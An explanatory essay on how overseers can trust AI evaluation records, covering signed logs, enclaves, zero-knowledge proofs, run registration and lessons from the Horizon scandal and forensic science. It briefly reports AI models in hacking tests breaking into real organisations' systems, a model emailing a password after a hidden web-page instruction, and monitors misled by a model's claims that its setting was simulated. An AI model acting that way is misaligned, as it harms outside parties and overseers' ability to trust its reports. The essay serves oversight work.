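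These tools are mature. Software updates rely on signatures, an internet standard for timestamps dates from 2001, and web browsers use public logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. Formats for AI evaluations are much newer. Bousetouane's specification for testing AI agents gives each evaluation record a hash and fixes the rules for interpreting it. Those rules are divided into 41 modules, each identified by version and hash, so a developer can't redefine a failure without leaving a trace. Open-source software already implements the specification, but Bousetouane describes it as a first step towards a common standard.

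### Hardware attestation

Hashes and signatures cannot show that the hashed model produced the replies in the log, because a developer could hash one set of weights and run another. Hardware attestation addresses this with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or change. A chip hashes the software that starts inside the enclave and signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract.

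Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works in three steps:

1. If the model is too large for the enclave, the enclave makes a compressed version and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two.
2. The developer and the tester check the enclave's signed measurement. The developer then sends in encrypted weights, and the tester sends in encrypted test code and questions, so neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement in a public log, linking the hashes of the model, code and questions to the result.
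3. When a customer later uses the model, a new enclave compares the model's hash with the logged one and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model and its score.

This establishes that a particular program, given a particular model and a particular set of questions, produced a particular result. It also prevents honest mistakes, such as mixing up two models' results or releasing the wrong version. But everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, here Amazon, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so each party can choose which maker to trust. But a single broken enclave could then leak the weights or the questions.

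The prototype cannot yet handle the largest models. It ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, at fewer than two words a second. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar machine without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor, the usual chip for such models. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as normal use, but only about 2.2 times as expensive as the similar machine, which also ran the model without a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could cut the overhead to about five times. However, the ones they considered could not spread one protected model across several chips, which the largest models require.

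### Zero-knowledge proofs of computation

A zero-knowledge proof can let people rely on mathematics instead of trusting the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. Software then translates the model's calculation into a huge system of equations and produces a short proof that the committed weights produce a particular output from a particular input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

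The proof is reliable only if the underlying cryptography is sound and the equations match the model, including how it rounds numbers. Some versions also require that someone carried out a one-time setup honestly. Even when these conditions hold, the proof covers only the model's calculation. If a model reads a web page during a test, the proof can show how the model responded to the text it received, but not that the website sent that text.

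Speed is the main obstacle. According to Schnabl and colleagues, a 2024 system that uses zero-knowledge proofs to verify a model's calculations is orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. That makes these proofs more realistic for small models or short scoring programs than for an agent that works for ten hours.

### What a perfect chain misses

All these tools support the first link in an overseer's reasoning, that the record is what its presenter says it is. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs also support the second, that the record correctly states what happened, at least for events inside the computer. None of the tools does much to support the other two links.

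A secure record of an AI evaluation could preserve a mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its Claude models were supposed to break into fictional companies on a sealed network. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, knew about the error at the time. A hash of the prompt would still have matched, and a signed transcript would have preserved the false description of the test. A signed record of the network settings could have exposed the error, but only if someone had compared it with the prompt.

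A faulty scorer, such as the one that counted apologies as refusals, can also pass every check. The *Attestable Audits* prototype makes such faults harder to find because its enclave releases only an overall score, not the replies behind it. A regulator with access to the test code could still look for faults there.

The tested model may also differ from the released one. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. Some of the gap came from other differences in setup. On a test of toxic output, the two scored almost the same, at 2.4% and 2.6% (12 and 13 of 500 replies). The signed link between the two models proves that one is a compressed copy of the other, but not that the copy is equally safe.

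A tested system and a released product can have identical weights and still differ. Anthropic ran its hacking tests without the filters against cyberattacks that accompany its released models. It later found that the filters on one of those models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it had first reported. The tests therefore made the released products look more dangerous than they were. A developer who tests with filters on and sells access without them would make its product look safer than it is. The third step of *Attestable Audits* can detect a change of model, but it cannot cover an email account that a customer connects afterwards.

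### Runs left out

Omitting runs can make a mediocre result look excellent. Suppose a model has a 1 in 500 chance of giving in to each harmful request. It has a 37% chance of getting through 500 requests without a failure. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes only the best run, the chance that the published run has no failures rises to 90%.

American courts have two rules for partial records that are useful models here. Under Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, often called the rule of completeness, when one party introduces all or part of a statement, the other side can require the introduction, at the same time, of any other part or any other statement that the court ought in fairness to consider with it. Since December 2023, the rule has covered unrecorded conversations and has applied even if the missing part would otherwise be inadmissible hearsay.

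A model's transcript isn't necessarily a "statement" in the legal sense, but the principle is easy to apply to one. A developer who shows an overseer the message in which a model refuses to send a password should also have to show the next message, in case the model sends it there. Likewise, a developer who shows one of five runs should have to show the other four. The principle requires only what is needed for fairness, so a crashed run from a different test could stay out. Its weakness is that the other side has to at least suspect that something is missing.

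Under Rule 1006, a party can use a summary, chart or calculation to prove the contents of records too bulky to examine in court, but it must make the originals or copies available to the other parties at a reasonable time and place. The originals must be admissible, though since December 2024 the rule has been explicit that nobody has to introduce them as evidence. A published refusal rate is a summary of this kind, so by the standard of Rule 1006 it should count for little if nobody outside the company can examine the transcripts behind it.

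Sometimes a developer can release only a few transcripts because the rest contain private data or dangerous instructions. A structure of hashes called a Merkle tree can make this selective disclosure safer. To build it, a program hashes each of the 500 transcripts, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. Once the developer has published that final hash, it can release any one transcript with no more than nine other hashes, and anyone can confirm that the transcript belongs to the set.

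The overseer should choose which transcripts to open, and only after the developer has published the final hash. If 25 of the 500 transcripts contain a harmful answer and the overseer opens 50 at random, the chance of missing all 25 is about 7%. If the overseer opens 100, it is about 0.3%. A developer who chose the sample could avoid all 25. Even a random sample cannot include a transcript that the developer left out of the tree.

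### Searching 481 million transcripts

Honest developers can lose track of their records as well. After finding the first three hacking incidents in July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The set was incomplete because the company had relied on an "agentic search", carried out by an AI system, which missed a group of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

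This is a good argument for the duty in Rule 1006 to make the originals available, because preparing the records for an outsider exposed the gap before METR had found anything wrong.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. The larger set included all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many other evaluations and records from training. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

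A person would need more than 900 years to read the full set at one minute each, so any conclusion about it must rely on automated tools. The strength of that conclusion depends on how often the two stages miss a real incident. Finding the four known incidents was a useful but small test. A search that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time, and the people who designed this one already knew what the four looked like. The second stage also calls for caution because some other automated monitors that Anthropic tried on the incidents missed the one that concerned the company most. Those monitors treated the model's written claims that its surroundings were simulated as true.

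Even so, the wider search is much better evidence than the first. It covered tests that nobody had suspected of having internet access, so it depended far less on guessing correctly where to look. It could still have missed incidents that left no obvious address in the text or that were recorded in transcripts outside the 481 million.

### Records that nobody made

A search cannot find events that nobody recorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's safety filters from blocking messages on the platforms where contractors rated its models. The setting also turned off logging for messages the filters would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access. The raw conversations survived, so the company could review them, but anyone who relied on the log of flagged messages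 would have seen no sign of a problem.

According to *The AI Evaluability Gap*, most organisations deploy AI systems without recording the data they would need to explain a later failure, and by the time someone asks for that evidence, it can't be recovered.

The best protection is to register each run before it starts. The developer enters a numbered notice in a public append-only log, with hashes of the model and the test plan, and later adds the result. If run 3 has a notice but no result, the overseer can ask what happened to it. Having the software post results only at the end offers less protection, because whoever controls the machine can switch it off when the score looks bad. *Attestable Audits* explicitly excludes attacks that shut a system down from the threats it defends against.

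Registration can't expose a test that the developer ran secretly on another computer. To find one, an overseer needs records that the testing team doesn't control, such as the company's bills for computing time. If the bills show five times as much computing as the registered runs required, the overseer has a reason to ask about the rest. Confidence that the register is complete is therefore a matter of degree, and it grows as independent records agree.

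### The Horizon case

The British Post Office scandal is the best-known example of people trusting computer records too much. From around 2000, Post Office branches kept their accounts on Horizon, a system made by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran it responsible, and often prosecuted. But Horizon was faulty, and the BBC puts the number of sub-postmasters wrongly accused at more than 900.

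In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create apparent shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. Some Horizon records therefore had an integrity problem, which hashes and a public log might have exposed. But these measures would not have corrected the bugs. If Horizon miscalculated a balance and then hashed it, the hash would still match the incorrect balance. The printout would be an authentic record of Horizon's calculation, even if it showed a shortfall when the sub-postmaster had taken no money.

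In July 2025 the public inquiry concluded that Post Office bosses should have known about the faults in Horizon but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. The accused had little chance of proving the data wrong. BCS, the British professional body for computing, told the government that defendants in such cases had struggled to get the system logs and error reports that could have undermined the evidence, Computer Weekly reported. An overseer who sees a developer's scores but not its bug reports and failed runs is in a similar position.

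### The presumption that computers work

English law made the sub-postmasters' position harder. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone offering computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded in 1997 that the section "serves no useful purpose" and that courts could presume proper functioning instead. Parliament repealed it in 1999. Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty* that the repeal revived an older presumption from case law, under which the defendant has to show that the computer was not working correctly.

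Lawyers can overstate this presumption's role in the Horizon cases. Prosecutors apparently never invoked it, according to an account posted by BoingBoing (2024), though the account argues that the attitude behind it still affected the trials. That seems plausible, since prosecutors would not need to invoke the presumption if the court already assumed the computer was accurate.

The presumption has a practical justification. Criminal trials involve many routine computer records, such as phone bills and bank statements, and most are correct. Requiring an expert to vouch for every one would be slow and expensive. But to rebut the presumption, the defendant needs evidence of a fault, which is usually held by the organisation that runs the computer.

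In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the UK government asked for views on reform between January and April 2025. Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) contains an amendment from Baroness Chakrabarti that would have abolished the presumption. Under the amendment, courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Routine records such as phone bills could still have been admitted easily, but in a serious dispute the party offering the evidence would have had to show that it was reliable.

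Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that the minister seemed determined to use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, instead of legislation. He also described a letter in which the minister compared other countries' laws and wrote that in France, digital evidence must be shown to be both reliable and unaltered. That requirement separates two questions that the Horizon prosecutions conflated. Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could argue their case without proper access to the system, as Parallel Parliament records. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026, and the bill became law as the *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (UK Parliament, 2026).

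Procedural reform has achieved less so far. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer was working correctly. The Committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. According to its *1 May 2026 agenda*, the rules would encourage compliance with conditions already in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One of these, in section 129, requires proof that any information a person entered into a machine was accurate. That would help if a clerk had typed in the wrong amount, but not if Horizon had added up the right amounts incorrectly.

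The draft belongs in Part 20 of the Criminal Procedure Rules, which covers hearsay. The next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change Part 20. Six years after the High Court's findings about Horizon became final, English criminal courts still presumed that computers work unless someone produced evidence to the contrary.

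## What did forensic science learn from genuine samples that were misread?

Horizon miscalculated balances, so its printouts were genuine records of wrong figures. In forensic science, the error has often come later, when an expert drew a conclusion that a correct measurement of a genuine sample could not support. The closest precedent for a disputed AI record is comparative bullet-lead analysis, which American investigators began using in the 1960s and the FBI abandoned in 2005.

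### Bullets from the same lead

Investigators usually link a bullet to a gun by the scratches the barrel leaves on it. If they never find the gun, or the bullet is too mangled, they need another method. FBI chemists measured seven elements, including antimony and copper, in the crime-scene bullet and in the suspect's unused cartridges. If all seven amounts agreed closely enough, the examiner could tell the jury that the bullets probably came from the same "source".

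In 2002 the FBI asked the National Research Council of the US National Academies to review the method. In *Forensic Analysis* (2004), the council's committee endorsed the chemistry, calling the FBI's instruments the best available and its choice of elements appropriate, but criticized the statistics. The FBI's written procedure could chain bullets into one large group even if those at opposite ends differed, and examiners seemed to be following a different, unwritten procedure. The committee thought that better statistical tests would give examiners a sound basis for saying that two bullets matched.

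The main difficulty was interpreting a match. American manufacturers make most bullets from recycled lead, largely from car batteries. They melt it, cast it into blocks, press the blocks into wire and cut the wire into slugs. The committee estimated that a single batch of uniform composition could yield from 12,000 to 35 million small .22-calibre bullets, or 240 to 700,000 boxes of 50.

Some manufacturers also mix bullets from different batches in storage bins before packing them, and FBI researchers had found as many as 14 compositions in one box. Bullets from one box could therefore differ in composition, and some could match bullets in a box sold to someone else. Nobody knew how often separate batches had the same composition, or how ammunition was distributed around the country. In a small town supplied from a single shipment, many gun owners might have matching bullets.

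A prosecutor could move from the chemistry to the defendant through four claims:

1. The two bullets have the same composition, within the limits of measurement.
2. They came from the same batch of lead.
3. They came from the same box.
4. The bullet at the crime scene came from the defendant.

The National Research Council accepted testimony on the first claim and a cautious version of the second, that a match makes a common batch more probable. It found that the data did not support any statement about a particular box, and advised witnesses to avoid the word "box" because it would mislead jurors. It also said that experts should not give a probability that the bullet came from the defendant. The third claim depends on how manufacturers pack bullets and the fourth on who bought them, and more precise chemistry would not establish either.

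The committee thought the method still had some value, because a match could add to other evidence in some cases and a mismatch could help to clear a suspect.

The FBI's first press release, *National Academy of Sciences Releases FBI-Commissioned Study on Bullet Lead Analysis*, opened with the finding that the FBI's instruments were sound. The FBI then suspended bullet lead analysis, reviewed the study's recommendations for 14 months and ended the testing permanently in September 2005. According to the FBI (2007), the main reason was that neither scientists nor manufacturers could say definitively how significant a match was.

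By then the FBI had used the test in about 2,500 cases, and prosecutors had presented the results at trial in fewer than a fifth of them. The FBI wrote to about 300 laboratories and other agencies that had received positive results. Two years later, reporters and the Innocence Project, a group that works to free wrongly convicted people, alerted the bureau to questionable testimony in some trials. The FBI agreed to review transcripts and to start checking whether its examiners' testimony matched their laboratory reports. That check is useful because a witness can overstate a cautious report in court.

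### Can the method work, and did it work this time?

In 2009 the National Research Council published a much broader review, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers, summarised its findings in a 2016 follow-up, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The problems were systemic and not limited to a few rogue analysts. Laboratories varied widely in training and resources. Many of the fields that compare marks, such as bitemarks and toolmarks, had no well-defined way to determine error rates and had not studied how rare the marks were. Prosecutors were presenting much of this evidence "without any meaningful scientific validation".

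PCAST separated two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies show that it is repeatable (one examiner gets the same result twice from the same samples), reproducible (different examiners agree) and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Validity as applied requires that the examiner in a court case be demonstrably able to use the method reliably, have done so in that case, and claim no more for the result than the studies support. The two kinds correspond to the last two requirements of Rule 702, which grew out of *Daubert*.

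Courts need evidence both that a forensic method is reliable and that the laboratory applied it correctly. Analysis of DNA from a single person shows why. The method is among the best founded in forensic science, and the chance that two unrelated people share a full profile is tiny. But the chance that someone swapped two tubes is much higher, and validation studies cannot show whether that happened in a particular case.

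The same division applies to the refusal test. A developer might show that its scoring program agrees with human judges on thousands of chatbot replies, which would support the program's foundational validity. An overseer would still need to know whether the developer ran that version of the program, with the same instructions, on similar replies.

PCAST would not accept experience, certificates, codes of ethics or agreement among practitioners as a substitute for measured accuracy. It wrote that without an estimate of accuracy, an examiner's statement that two samples are similar "has no probative value".

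### How a black-box study works

Researchers can separately check each step of an objective method, such as DNA analysis of a single person's sample. Fingerprint and firearms examiners rely on judgment, so their methods have no fixed steps to check. PCAST therefore called for black-box studies, in which researchers ignore how examiners reach their answers and count how often the answers are right.

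The researchers prepare pairs of samples, such as a smudged print and a clear one, and know which pairs come from the same finger and which come from different fingers. Many examiners judge many pairs as "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive", without knowing how many match. The researchers then count the false positives, which are identifications of samples from different sources. PCAST wanted the samples to resemble those in real cases and the organisers to have no stake in the outcome.

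PCAST reported each error rate with a 95% upper confidence bound, because a study can have few errors by chance. If examiners make no mistakes in 100 independent comparisons, the true error rate could still reasonably be as high as 3%. With only ten comparisons, it could be as high as 26%. PCAST thought jurors should hear these bounds because underestimating the error rate is more dangerous than overestimating it.

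| Study | False positives among definite answers | Estimated rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory, 2014 | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

In the FBI study, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints. To make the different-source pairs realistic, the researchers searched a database of 58 million people's prints for close lookalikes, much as police do when they have no suspect. The Miami-Dade researchers did not select lookalikes this way, which should have made their test easier, yet they found a far higher error rate. They suspected that 35 of their 42 false positives were clerical errors. Without those, the upper bound on the false positive rate would be 1 in 73, but PCAST objected to removing errors after seeing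 the results. A clerical error would also incriminate a suspect just as a misread print would.

PCAST concluded that fingerprint analysis is foundationally valid but that examiners make many more mistakes than most jurors would expect. Mock jurors in one experiment estimated the false-positive rate at 1 in 5.5 million. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified to an error rate of 1 in 11 million.

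Firearms examiners had also claimed near-perfect accuracy, and many of their studies seemed to confirm it. In four of these studies, examiners matched bullets or cartridge cases to a small set of guns that always included the right one, so they could do well by always picking the closest match. They made only two false identifications in more than 10,000 answers. In the Ames study, where the right gun was often absent, the rate of false identifications was more than 70 times as high. An AI developer makes a scoring program's test similarly easy by using only replies that are obviously refusals or obviously harmful.

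The Ames Laboratory, a US government laboratory with no connection to law enforcement, tested 218 examiners, and five of them made 20 of the 22 false positives. The average false positive rate therefore overstated how often most of these examiners erred and greatly understated it for a few. This is why PCAST also wanted regular, demanding tests of each examiner who testifies.

In 2016, PCAST found that firearms analysis fell short of foundational validity because a single well-designed study was not enough to show that the result was reproducible. It found no appropriate studies to support identifying a particular shoe from its print, and it judged bitemark analysis so poor that it advised against spending much money on improving it.

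A second large firearms study, *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021), estimated false-positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, with upper bounds of 1.42% and 1.57%. The researchers, from the Ames Laboratory and the FBI, had chosen guns and ammunition that make comparison difficult. The study is substantial new evidence for the method, but PCAST had asked for studies by more than one group, and several of these researchers had also worked on the first one. The rates also depend on how the team counted inconclusive answers.

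### What hair examiners told juries

Hair examiners compare features such as colour and thickness under a microscope. In 2002 FBI scientists used DNA to recheck hairs from earlier cases. Of 80 pairs that examiners had found indistinguishable, nine (11%) came from different people.

Unlike the rates in the table, this 11% is the share of apparent matches that were wrong. It depends partly on how often the police had the right suspect. If they nearly always did, even a useless method would produce few wrong matches. Hair comparison could therefore be less accurate than 11% suggests.

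The FBI and the Justice Department began reviewing old hair testimony in 2012. By March 2015, they had checked 268 trials in which such testimony was used against the defendant, according to *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, a page from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). The jury had heard erroneous statements in 257 of them, or 96%. Defendants received the death penalty in at least 35 of the trials, and reviewers found errors in 33 of those. NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) reports that 26 of 28 examiners had given flawed testimony or written flawed reports.

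The examiners erred in explaining what a match meant. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis here's how the FBI got it wrong* (2017) explains that some stated or implied that a hair could belong to only one person, which nobody can establish with a microscope. Others gave the match a statistical weight. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that examiners had no written standards for explaining their results in court until 2012.

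A witness could correctly find two hairs indistinguishable and still mislead the jury by saying this made the defendant the source. Rechecking the hair would not expose that kind of error, so the reviewers had to read the transcripts. The 96% therefore does not mean that examiners matched the wrong hair in that share of trials, or that those defendants were innocent.

### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

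After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, investigators found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. An FBI examiner concluded with "100 percent certainty" that it belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, although the Spanish authorities could not confirm the match. FBI agents arrested Mayfield, but the print was not his.

Both prints were genuine, but seeing Mayfield's print changed how the examiner read the one from Madrid. The examiner had originally marked seven points on the Madrid print, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's better. PCAST quotes the Justice Department's inspector general, who found that after noticing about ten unusual similarities, FBI examiners began to "find" features in the Madrid print that were not there. They also overlooked "important differences", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to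 FBI's Sloppy Work* (2006).

Other information can also sway examiners. In a 2006 experiment, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that he or she had judged to match about five years earlier. The researchers said the prints were the ones from the FBI's famous mistake, but told the examiners to ignore this. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. The prints had not changed, so the experiment shows that context can alter an examiner's verdict, although five people are too few to measure the size of the effect.

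FBI scientists later found that in more than 90% of identifications, examiners changed their markings on the crime-scene print after seeing a print that appeared to match. Some of those changes may have been improvements, since a clear print can help an examiner notice a real detail in a smudged one. But unless the examiner recorded the original markings, nobody can later tell which details the examiner saw at first and which they marked only after the comparison.

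PCAST supported several remedies:

- In sequential examination, the examiner documents the crime-scene print before seeing any suspect's print, and records later changes separately.
- The laboratory withholds irrelevant information, such as a confession or an eyewitness's choice.
- In blind verification, a second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first one's conclusion.
- Managers slip test samples into ordinary casework, so that examiners do not know when someone is testing them.

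For verification to be blind, a laboratory has to send the second examiner exclusions and inconclusive results as well as identifications. If it sends only identifications, the second examiner can guess the first one's answer.

The Justice Department suggested to PCAST that two examiners' error rates should be multiplied. By that calculation, the FBI study's estimate implies that two examiners would make the same false identification only once in about 365,000 comparisons. PCAST rejected the calculation because a deceptive pair of prints may fool both examiners. The Miami-Dade study provides some evidence that a second look helps. Second examiners checked 15 of its false positives and repeated none, calling 13 exclusions and two inconclusive. PCAST considered 15 cases too few to yield a reliable rate.

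These precautions would suit people who read AI transcripts. Two reviewers could each record what a model did before learning what the other thought or which company built it. If both have already heard that the model "tried to deceive its testers", their agreement will be much weaker evidence.

### Whose trace, what activity, what offence?

Even if the print on the bag had been Mayfield's, prosecutors would still have had to show how it got there and whether he took part in the bombing. In the 1990s, British forensic scientists including Roger Cook and Ian Evett arranged such questions into levels, which they called a hierarchy of propositions. The table applies these levels to the Madrid print and, by analogy, to the model that emailed a password to a stranger.

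| Level | The Madrid fingerprint | The emailed password |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Did this person leave the print? | Did the released model write the email? |
| Activity | Did he touch the bag while preparing the attack, or earlier and innocently? | Did the model obey an instruction hidden in a web page, or did a tester tell it to send the password? |
| Offence | Did he knowingly help to carry out the bombing? | Did the model breach the safety standard that its developer had promised to meet? |

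Strong evidence of whom a sample came from may not help show how it got there. For example, police might find a man's DNA on a window handle after a burglary, with a one-in-a-billion chance that an unrelated person would share the profile. The man might agree that the DNA is his but say he opened the window when he visited the house the week before. The one-in-a-billion figure would not help settle this dispute, because both sides agree on the source. The court would need to know how long DNA lasts on a handle and how much a burglar would leave compared with a guest.

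When jurors hear an enormous number from a scientist, they can easily take it as a measure of the whole case against the defendant. The scientist may encourage this mistake without saying anything false, by never mentioning that the number concerns only the source of the sample.

The offence level usually includes matters outside the scientist's field. Even if the man opened the window on the night of the burglary, the owner may have asked him to collect something. A jury can weigh that explanation, but a DNA analyst has no special knowledge of it.

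Bullet lead analysis involved the same mistake at a lower level. A match in composition supported the claim that bullets came from the same batch of lead, but witnesses or lawyers could go further and claim that they came from the same box, and that the box was the defendant's. In the AI case, a hash and a signed log might prove beyond serious doubt which model wrote the email. Investigators would still need the web page, the tester's instructions and the rest of the transcript to decide between the two accounts of the activity.

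### The case against PCAST

The FBI called the PCAST report "erroneous" and "overbroad", according to The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016). The National District Attorneys Association (NDAA, 2016) argued that several PCAST members had a stake in the outcome, even though PCAST wanted validation studies to be run by people without one. It is fair to hold PCAST to its own standard, but bias among its members could not explain the examiners' errors in the two fingerprint studies it relied on most, because both studies came from law enforcement.

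The Justice Department also said that PCAST had overlooked many published studies. PCAST asked the Department and others to name them (PCAST, 2017). Twenty-six parties replied, citing more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already reviewed. In late December 2016 the Department told PCAST that it had no additional studies to offer.

Many practitioners thought a field could establish its validity in other ways, such as through long experience or research into how features vary. A committee of fingerprint specialists compared forensic science with medicine, in which doctors often rely on judgment when there are no good studies. PCAST answered that doctors treat patients with their consent and for their benefit, and that no law requires doctors' methods to be proven reliable. A committee that covers hair analysis wrote that the field's unknown error rate did not make it "any less scientific".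 PCAST considered the unknown error rate the central problem, and it had the better argument, because studies showing that hair varies between people are a reason to try comparing hairs but cannot show how often examiners are wrong.

The fingerprint committee's stronger point was its concern that black-box studies would use up the funds for research into objective methods, which could eventually replace the examiner's judgment. PCAST partly agreed, and thought objective methods were now the better investment for fields that had already measured their accuracy.

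Objective methods also need testing. In a New York murder case, two computer programs gave different answers about whether a DNA mixture contained a tiny contribution from the defendant. The judge excluded the evidence because the programs had not been tested enough on samples of that kind. One developer told PCAST that such tests were unnecessary because his program's mathematics made it impossible to implicate an innocent person. PCAST was not persuaded, because the mathematics depends on assumptions about how DNA behaves in a real sample, and those assumptions can be wrong.

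The Justice Department returned to the subject in January 2021 with its *Statement on the PCAST Report*, after several courts had cited PCAST when limiting firearms testimony. The statement argues that the rules of measurement science do not apply to pattern examiners, because they compare features by eye and do not measure them. It says that there is no single way to validate a method, and that no single error rate fits every laboratory, examiner and case. It adds that studies leave out safeguards such as a second examiner's review, and it considers the chance to retest the evidence the best protection for an innocent person. The Innocence Project (2021) replied that the statement "misstates basic scientific principles".

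The claim about measurement matters little, because people can count how often a verbal answer is wrong. The Department was right that an error rate from a study may not apply to a particular case. But for the same reason, a witness can't assume that the rate in the case is lower. PCAST had noted that errors could be more common in real casework, where examiners may know things that bias them.

Retesting is a safeguard, as the Spanish authorities showed when they did not confirm the Mayfield fingerprint match. It works best when the second examiner is free to disagree. It could not have fixed bullet-lead analysis, because a second laboratory would have measured the same seven elements and found the same match.

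PCAST recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency with no role in prosecutions, evaluate forensic methods regularly. NIST has since reviewed several fields. In a 2021 draft on DNA mixtures, it reported that too little data was public for outsiders to judge how reliable the methods were. In a review of bitemark analysis, first issued as a draft in 2022, it found that the field lacked a sufficient scientific foundation.

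### What counts as an error?

Critics and defenders of firearms analysis can take very different error rates from the same study, because they disagree about "inconclusive". Chumbley and colleagues obtained these answers for bullets, leaving out a small number that they could not classify:

| True origin | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun (1,405 comparisons) | 1,076 (76.6%) | 288 (20.5%) | 41 (2.9%) |
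| Different guns (2,842 comparisons) | 20 (0.7%) | 1,861 (65.5%) | 961 (33.8%) |

The false-positive rate is 0.7% (20 out of 2,842) if inconclusive answers stay in the total but never count as mistakes, and 2.0% (20 out of 981) if researchers leave them out. If every inconclusive answer about different guns counts as a mistake, the error rate is 66%.

Researchers have almost always counted inconclusive answers as correct, according to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022). PCAST preferred to leave them out of error rates, because the evidence against a defendant normally comes from a definite answer. It gave the hypothetical example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive answers and ten false positives in 1,000 tests. If all answers were counted, the method's error rate would be 1%, even though every definite answer would be wrong.

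Other researchers would count some inconclusive answers as errors. Dror and a colleague proposed doing so when a sample contains enough information for a definite answer. If inconclusive answers never counted as errors, an examiner who knows they are in a study could avoid mistakes by calling every hard pair inconclusive, and then be bolder in real cases. But someone has to decide which samples contain enough information. If a panel of experts decides, the study partly measures whether examiners agree with the panel, which may be wrong.

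Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), who work at NIST but were not writing on its behalf, argue in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* that the search for the right error rate is misguided. They count an inconclusive answer as neither correct nor incorrect, because it makes no claim about where a bullet came from. A method that always answers "inconclusive" is useless, but it never makes a false identification or a false exclusion, so its error rate is zero, the same as that of a method that is always right. They would instead give users a full table of how often the method gives each answer for each true origin.

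The full table also shows that examiners answered "inconclusive" about three times as often when the bullets came from different guns as when they came from the same gun. No version of the error rate shows this difference. In this study, an inconclusive answer was therefore mild evidence that the guns were different, and a juror who treated it as no evidence would overlook a point in the defendant's favour.

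Swofford and colleagues add that the table applies to a case only if the examiner followed the method that produced it. An examiner who skipped the sequential steps, or worked on a bullet far more damaged than those in the study, would need a different table, which may not exist.

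## How far can one genuine result move belief?

In the firearms study by the Ames Laboratory and the FBI, examiners were about three times as likely to answer "inconclusive" when the bullets came from different guns as when they came from the same gun. That number is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if a stated rival claim is true. An overseer can use the same calculation to judge how much a genuine AI test result should count.

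### From the ratio to a probability

Evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1 supports the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 supports the rival. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence is equally probable under both, so it gives no reason to change one's mind. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), connect the ratio to Rule 401's definition of relevance.

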